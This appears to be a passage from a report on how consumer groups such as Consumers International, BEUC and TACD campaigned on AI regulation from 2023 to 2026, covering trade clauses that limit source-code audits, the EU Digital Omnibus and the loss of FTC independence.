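Consumers International (2024) released the results on 23 April together with its policy proposals, *Our vision for Fair and Responsible AI for Consumers* (2024). The proposals have four priorities:

1. Open and accessible digital markets, including affordable internet access and respect for privacy.
2. High standards of consumer protection, with independent monitoring of AI companies.
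3. Inclusive governance, in which companies disclose how they select training data and consumer advocates help to develop the rules.
4. Redress and representation for people whom AI harms.

The federation based its priorities on the UN Guidelines for Consumer Protection, which set out broad principles for governments. It acknowledged that the guidelines were too general for generative AI and that more direct regulation had to complement them, but it didn't say what the new laws should contain. It asked governments to work with it and with UNCTAD to uphold the priorities. Its detailed list of actions was for the companies that develop and deploy generative AI.

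TACD's resolution of May 2023 overlaps with this list but differs in whom it addresses and how far it goes.

| Subject | TACD, 2023 | Consumers International, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main addressee | EU and US authorities | Developers and deployers |
| Systems covered | AI in general | Commercial generative AI |
| Uses to ban | Seven | None |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of high-risk systems | A way for third parties to test generative AI |
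| Training data | No indiscriminate scraping | No personal data without express, time-limited consent; nothing from data brokers |
| Significant decisions | Objection, explanation, human review and collective redress | Objection, explanation and collective redress |

The difference in scope partly explains why Consumers International named no uses to ban. Most of the seven uses TACD wanted banned, such as predictive policing and facial analysis in public, are not typical uses of a commercial chatbot. The vision paper comes closest to a ban by demanding that companies keep a model off the market if it fails standard tests of trustworthiness. "Trusted consumer advocates" would have to accept the criteria for these tests. This would give consumer groups more power over product launches than TACD asked for, but Consumers International did not say who would choose the advocates or who would stop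 a company that went ahead anyway.

The demand on personal data is strict too, and hard to carry out. A company can delete someone's record from a dataset when their consent expires, but a model already trained on that record may retain some information from it. The federation didn't explain what should happen to the model. Its list also left out the legal duty to disclose AI that Weissman had asked for during the campaign.

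On enforcement, the federation was closer to its European members. It cited Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, a US Federal Trade Commissioner, who had argued at its Nairobi congress in December 2023 that many regulators could already act under consumer law. One of its examples of harm supports her argument, since Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. CPRC, whose work Consumers International also cited, rightly noted that such laws help only if authorities have the power to investigate and impose remedies.

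### BEUC's part and the other European links

Consumers International's campaign page, which like the debate programme is titled *World Consumer Rights Day 2024* (2024), has one line on BEUC. It appears in a list of members' activities and credits BEUC with publishing recommendations for the AI Act. These are probably the recommendations BEUC issued on 25 July 2023, when the EU institutions were negotiating the final text. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, BEUC wants European Parliament's approach to prevail in interinstitutional negotiations*, BEUC wanted the text to follow the Parliament's position on most points. If the campaign page refers to these, the campaign publicised work that BEUC had already done in Brussels for another purpose.

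The published list of participants in the chatbot exercise doesn't include BEUC. The list has only 25 entries, although 35 members took part, so BEUC's absence from it doesn't completely rule out its participation. The two European organisations listed are Which? and the Cyprus Consumers Association.

The Norwegian Consumer Council had more influence on the content. Consumers International drew on the council's 2023 report, to which BEUC had contributed, for the argument that consumer law is a practical starting point for regulating AI. The Ford Foundation, which funds TACD's digital committee through BEUC, also funded Consumers International's digital rights programme, including the vision paper and the chatbot exercise.

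ANEC, which represents European consumers in setting technical standards, held an online training session on 12 March. Two consumer experts, Liz Coll and Julie Hunter, explained how international AI standards relate to EU work and how civil society groups can influence them, according to CEN-CENELEC's *World Consumer Rights Day 2024* (2024). BEUC and TACD had complained a year earlier that industry dominated standard-setting. Training can help with consumer groups' lack of expertise, but they also need the money and staff to attend years of technical meetings.

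### Consumers International's AI work since 2024

The clearest later link with BEUC is the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. BEUC (2025) announced that it would represent European consumers there alongside its French and Norwegian members and Consumers International. BEUC also organised a closed-door event for policymakers, regulators and civil society on competition in AI and ways to hold the industry accountable.

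Consumers International once had an AI Advocacy Lab, but its current page, *Artificial Intelligence*, doesn't mention it. The page describes an AI Advisory Group of consumer advocates, businesses and policymakers, but doesn't list its members. There is no public sign that BEUC has had a role in the lab or the group. Working with companies gives Consumers International direct access to the people who build AI products. It also makes the group different from TACD, whose members must be independent of business.

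The federation surveyed its member organisations about AI in 2025. Privacy was a major concern for 90% of those who answered. According to Consumers International's *Consumer Voices in Action* (2026), 52% expected AI to have a positive effect on consumers, but only 42% trusted it. The publication does not state how many members answered.

Consumers International has also raised AI with more international bodies. It contributed a paper to an OECD forum on competition in December 2025 and attended the AI Impact Summit in India in 2026. That year it also sent a delegation with members from Brazil, Fiji, Germany and Indonesia to an UNCTAD expert meeting. It says it helped persuade governments there to set up a working group on protecting vulnerable consumers in the age of AI. The working group can't impose duties on companies, but it gives consumer groups a place to argue for such duties.

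On 22 September 2026 the federation launched a campaign for governments and companies to treat personal privacy as a public good. In *Reimagining Privacy in the AI Era*, it argued that an AI system can infer someone's health condition or money trouble by combining their purchases and location with the behaviour of millions of other people. Someone who refuses to share a diagnosis may therefore still reveal it. In 2024 the federation had wanted companies to obtain express consent before they trained on personal data, but it now argued that individual choice alone could no longer protect privacy.

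## Late 2023 to 2026: Defending existing rules in trade talks, Brussels and Washington

From late 2023, BEUC and TACD spent less effort asking for new AI rules and more defending existing ones. They saw threats to those rules in trade agreements, US tariff policy and, after the EU adopted the AI Act, the European Commission's own plans to simplify digital law. Meanwhile, the FTC, the US agency they relied on most, lost its independence from the president.

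### How a trade clause can obstruct an AI audit

To prevent forced technology transfer, many recent trade agreements forbid governments from demanding access to source code, the text of a program as programmers write it. The EU-UK agreement has such a clause, which Most Favoured Nation's *Digital Trade Rulez* reproduces. The clause makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect public safety online.

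Irion (2022) pointed out in *Algorithms Off-limits?* that these exceptions mostly cover a public body investigating a particular case. Suppose an EU law required the makers of all credit-scoring systems to show their code to an independent auditor before selling them. The auditor would not be a public body, and nobody would yet have accused the makers of anything. If a British maker objected, the EU would have to rely instead on the agreement's general exceptions and prove that it met their conditions. BEUC counted only two successes in nearly 48 cases in which governments relied on similar exceptions at the World Trade Organization (WTO), according to its *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025). That count covers only measures that another country challenged, so it leaves out the many that nobody disputes.

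An auditor can also test a system without reading its code, for example by submitting thousands of invented loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Doing this on a large scale requires access to the system's technical interface. Irion argued that the clause covers interfaces too, because programmers write them in source code. TACD repeated this point from an earlier study that Irion wrote for the German consumer group vzbv. Irion also received $5,000 from a fund that Public Citizen managed, so two TACD members helped pay for this line of research. But a University of Oxford policy brief, *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), also warned that source code provisions create uncertainty and may limit audits.

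The clause has already affected the AI Act. In April 2021 the Commission's trade department asked colleagues to remove references to "full" access to source code from the draft, according to a Euractiv report quoted in Most Favoured Nation. It also wanted access limited to checking whether a high-risk system complies with the law. The Commission made all the requested changes. Auffret (2023), BEUC's head of international affairs, wrote in *Civil society proposals to reconcile trade rules* that the changes made the work of authorities and outside experts "very complicated". The episode is good evidence that a trade agreement can narrow a domestic law, but inspectors kept a right of access, and Auffret cited no case in which they failed to get the code they needed.

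Business groups thought the danger was exaggerated. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) denied that such clauses stop a government from reviewing code in a specific investigation. It was right about the main US agreements, which expressly allow such reviews. The consumer groups have a stronger argument about routine checks before anyone has been harmed, which is when TACD wanted audits.

### The American withdrawal of October 2023

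More than 80 countries were negotiating rules on electronic commerce at the WTO, and the US had supported a ban on governments demanding source code since 2019. On 25 October 2023, the US withdrew that proposal, along with others on the free flow of data across borders. *US drops digital trade demands at WTO* (Lawder, 2023) reported that US officials wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. Among Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren welcomed the move, while Ron Wyden called it a win for China.

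TACD (2023) praised the decision five days later and urged the EU to rethink its own policy. In its activity report, TACD said that it had "successfully influenced" the US administration. Before the decision, it had raised the issue with US Trade Representative Katherine Tai and her EU counterpart in a letter of 20 March, *It's time to stop using trade rules to chill regulatory action* (2023).

Other accounts credit or blame different people. The House Oversight Committee (2024), whose Republican chairman was investigating the decision, focused on the Open Markets Institute and on Rethink Trade, a project of another American advocacy group. Lori Wallach of Rethink Trade had sent Tai's office a 21-page memo on digital trade rules in January 2023, two months before TACD's letter. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce obtained emails between Tai's office and the Open Markets Institute, Rethink Trade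 and Public Citizen. In a later release, the Chamber (2024) added that the FTC and the Justice Department had influenced US positions in a separate set of Asian trade talks. Tai said that advances in AI had been a wake-up call for her, according to CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows*.

None of these accounts mentions TACD. The Chamber and the committee's chairman opposed the decision and had a motive to exaggerate activists' influence, but no obvious motive to leave out TACD. Public Citizen is a prominent TACD member, so its access gives TACD's claim some indirect support. TACD was probably a fairly minor player among the many groups on the winning side.

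BEUC was more visibly involved in early 2024, when Tai visited its Brussels office. Four of the eight advocates in TACD's photograph of the meeting worked for BEUC. Soon afterwards the US left the EU's data protection and platform laws and the proposed AI Act out of its annual list of foreign trade barriers. TACD (2024) welcomed the omission and called it a direct result of its work, again without independent confirmation. But a year later, in April 2025, TACD was condemning a new edition that listed EU digital and privacy laws as barriers.

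### The EU keeps the clause

The EU did not follow the American example, and in July 2024 it concluded a digital trade agreement with Singapore that protects source code. BEUC, the digital rights network EDRi and the trade union confederation ETUC objected. In their *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025), they warned that authorities might struggle to check for discrimination in Singaporean AI systems used in Europe for credit scoring, hiring or insurance claims.

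BEUC instead wanted governments to deal with intellectual property theft through cooperation agreements, and argued that copyright and trade secrets law already protected companies. In October 2025, BEUC's *EP should not give consent to the EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (2025) asked the European Parliament's trade committee to withhold consent to the agreement.

It lost on 13 November, when Parliament approved the agreement by 515 votes to 93, with 33 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Trade Agreement between the European Union and the Republic of Singapore*. Supporters valued the legal certainty for businesses and the ban on forced technology transfer. EDRi's *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings* reported that members also rejected a motion to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the agreement was lawful.

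BEUC and Consumers Korea jointly made the same objection to an agreement with South Korea in BEUC's *EU-Korea Digital Trade Agreement* (2025). They supported the agreement's provisions on misleading practices and on cooperation between regulators. The EU and South Korea signed the agreement on 10 June 2026 with the source code clause in it, according to Regfollower, and it still needed Parliament's consent.

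The clause can also limit the EU's partners. *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance* (Kushe, 2026) argued that the EU can still examine AI systems under the AI Act, but that India, which has no similar law, may be unable to audit European systems before they cause harm.

### TACD's events of 2024 and the tariff dispute

TACD's AI work in 2024 consisted mainly of meetings. More than 90 people attended its online event in March on AI and the tracking behind online advertising. In June it held a roundtable in Washington on generative AI, where policymakers, academics and advocates discussed privacy, bias and energy use.

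After Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, TACD turned to tariffs. The new administration had threatened to impose them on European goods, partly because of EU digital laws. TACD asked it to stop using tariffs against those laws and asked the EU to keep enforcing them. At a European Parliament event in June, members repeated the request in front of Michael McGrath, the EU commissioner for justice and consumers, according to TACD (2025).

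In July, while the EU and the US were negotiating, TACD (2025) asked them to publish the text of any agreement. It expected the worst concessions to be informal and absent from the text, so it wanted Parliament and the member states to look for them before giving consent. In *The U.S. forcing the EU to accept a so-called deal* (2025), written after the two governments announced a deal, TACD applauded the EU for resisting the worst demands but objected to the coercion.

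Neither the July nor the September statement mentions AI. They matter here because a concession on one digital law would have made the AI Act easier to attack.

### The Digital Omnibus

The next challenge came on 19 November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. It had two parts, one on AI and one on data, as the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC) explains in *Digital Omnibus*.

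BEUC and TACD had already reacted to press reports about the drafts. BEUC (2025) wrote to the responsible commissioners on 12 November, and TACD's *Streamlining or deregulation?* (2025) followed two days later. TACD warned that the Commission might:

- narrow the definition of personal data, including health data;
- let companies track people online without asking for consent to cookies;
- let companies train AI on personal data without consent.

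The third change would rely on "legitimate interest", a legal ground in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that allows a company to use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's interests and rights. TACD argued that the change would help American and Chinese AI companies most and so undermine the EU's aim of digital independence. It wanted the Commission to stop any revision that weakened protection, consult the public on the full draft and enforce existing law better.

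Several of TACD's sentences are almost identical to BEUC's, and TACD linked to BEUC's letter, so this part of TACD's text was probably based on BEUC's. BEUC was more specific about the AI Act. It objected to delaying the Act's duties, to dropping the requirement that companies train their staff in AI, and to extending exemptions for small companies to somewhat larger ones.

On the day of the proposal, BEUC repeated in *EU's plan to simplify digital laws to benefit mainly large companies* (2025) that the changes would mainly benefit large non-European companies. This is plausible, since companies that already hold a lot of personal data gain most from permission to train on it. But neither BEUC nor TACD gave figures, and a European start-up that trains its own models could benefit too.

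BEUC turned to the member states on 16 December with *Consumer views on Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025). Its best argument was that the two parts of the proposals would together give companies more freedom to train AI on personal data just as the EU postponed the duties meant to control the riskiest systems.

BEUC also objected to the Commission's proposal to let companies process sensitive data to detect bias, fearing a loophole. This objection is harder to judge, because a bank that doesn't know its applicants' ethnicity will find it hard to tell whether its software treats ethnic groups differently. TACD itself had asked for yearly bias checks in its 2023 resolution. Whether the objection holds depends on how strictly the law limits what else companies may do with the data.

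### The case for simplification and the outcome

The European Commission argued for delay largely on practical grounds. It said member states had been slow to designate the authorities that would enforce the AI Act and the bodies that would assess some systems. Without those bodies, companies could not get the certificates they needed. *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), by the law firm Sidley, reports that businesses also complained of overlapping rules and uneven national enforcement.

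Sidley described more than a year of preparation and extensive feedback, whereas BEUC complained of a lack of consultation. Both accounts can be right, because BEUC acknowledged that the Commission had called for evidence but said it had not used the call to consult anyone on these particular changes. BEUC also criticised the lack of an impact assessment.

BEUC's appeal to the member states was unlikely to succeed from the start. Stieffatre writes in *BEUC urges Member States not to back European Commission's digital simplification package* that several governments already supported the changes and Germany wanted to go further.

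The AI part became law and took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. BEUC and TACD failed to prevent this delay. The amendment also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, from 2 December 2026.

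The other part of the package contains the proposals on personal data, cookies and AI training, which BEUC's *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus* (2026) continued to oppose. Parliament and the member states do not appear to have adopted these proposals by early December 2026, so the law on AI training that BEUC and TACD most wanted to protect had not yet changed.

### The FTC loses its independence

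In March 2025 President Trump dismissed FTC commissioners Alvaro Bedoya and Rebecca Kelly Slaughter. In TACD's *Statement on illegal dismissal of two FTC Commissioners*, Finn Myrstad of the Norwegian Consumer Council predicted less scrutiny of large technology companies in the US and called for faster enforcement in Europe.

On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in Trump v. Slaughter that a president may remove an FTC commissioner without giving a reason, overturning a 1935 precedent. The ruling went against TACD, which had called the dismissals illegal.

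The ruling also affects Europeans' personal data. Companies can easily send this data to the US because the Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. That decision relies on the FTC to supervise companies independently. On 9 July TACD (2026) asked McGrath to reassess the decision, revoke it if necessary and prepare a plan for businesses and individuals in case it stopped applying. TACD's co-chairs, Myrstad and Susan Weinstock of the Consumer Federation of America, signed the letter. It doesn't mention AI, but American AI services with European users also need to transfer data.

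According to the Insights Association, a market research lobby, the legal scholars Kenneth Propp, Theodore Christakis and Peter Swire argued that the ruling left intact the special court that hears Europeans' complaints about American surveillance. Their argument counters the privacy group noyb's claim that the court's independence was now in doubt, but not TACD's main point, which concerned the FTC's supervision of companies. The Insights Association conceded that this part of the arrangement remained open to challenge.

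In Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026), Max Noll suggested as a remedy that the president could issue an order protecting the independence of the FTC staff who supervise European data. Noll thought this unlikely, and a president could later repeal the order. The Commission's decision was still in force in August 2026.

### Why this weakens the groups' strategy

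The FTC had changed course on AI even before the ruling. In December 2025 it set aside its 2024 order barring Rytr from selling a review-writing service. Rytr's AI tool could turn a few words into a detailed customer review. The FTC now considered that its original complaint had not established a violation and that the order burdened innovation. Two Republican commissioners had dissented in 2024, arguing that the agency should not punish a company merely because someone might use its tool to deceive.

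TACD's complaints needed commissioners who were willing to apply broad rules on unfair and deceptive conduct to new products. A president can now replace commissioners who do this. An order against an AI company also deters other companies less if they expect the next commission to cancel it.

The FTC still protects consumers. In September 2025 it reached a $2.5 billion settlement with Amazon, which TACD celebrated as a result of its members' complaint. But the agency had brought that case in 2023, over subscriptions that were hard to cancel, so the settlement is weak evidence that the FTC would pursue a new complaint about AI.

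### What the American members did

American groups looked for other ways to act. In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America sent a complaint to state attorneys general as well as the FTC about chatbots that posed as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's platforms. State officials can enforce their own consumer laws whatever the FTC decides, although a company may then face different outcomes in different states.

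Public Citizen sued to find out how technology companies were lobbying the US Trade Representative. It believes the companies use trade rules and tariffs to weaken AI safety, privacy and competition laws in other countries. After nearly a year, the Trade Representative's office began to release emails, starting with those from the first two months of Trump's second term.

BEUC does not appear to have joined either action. In 2025 and 2026, it worked with the American groups on AI mainly through TACD's meetings and statements.

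### The 2026 annual meeting and the tariff deal

TACD's members met again from 20 to 22 April 2026 and invited policymakers to a roundtable on whether EU digital laws and their enforcement were "up for sale", according to TACD's *Consumer voices united in challenging transatlantic times* (2026). In a blog post about the roundtable, *If EU digital rules are weakened, consumers will pay the price*, TACD accepted that rules should be clear and enforcement efficient, but argued that slow enforcement was the bigger problem, since large platforms can delay cases and outspend regulators.

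In June the European Parliament approved the tariff deal, which runs until the end of 2029. BEUC was fairly positive about it in *EU-US deal on tariffs spares European consumers from higher prices* (2026). Most European exports would face a 15% tariff instead of the 30% the US had threatened. The EU had also added a clause that lets it suspend the deal if the US tries to force it to weaken consumer protection.

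TACD took a harder line the next day. In *EU and US consumer groups warn*, it expressed "deep disapproval" of the American approach, and Melanie Foley of Public Citizen predicted that pressure on EU rules would continue. Ann-Katrin Hamacher of vzbv, the European co-chair of TACD's trade committee, shared BEUC's wish to avoid a trade war but wanted the EU to suspend the deal if the threats went on.
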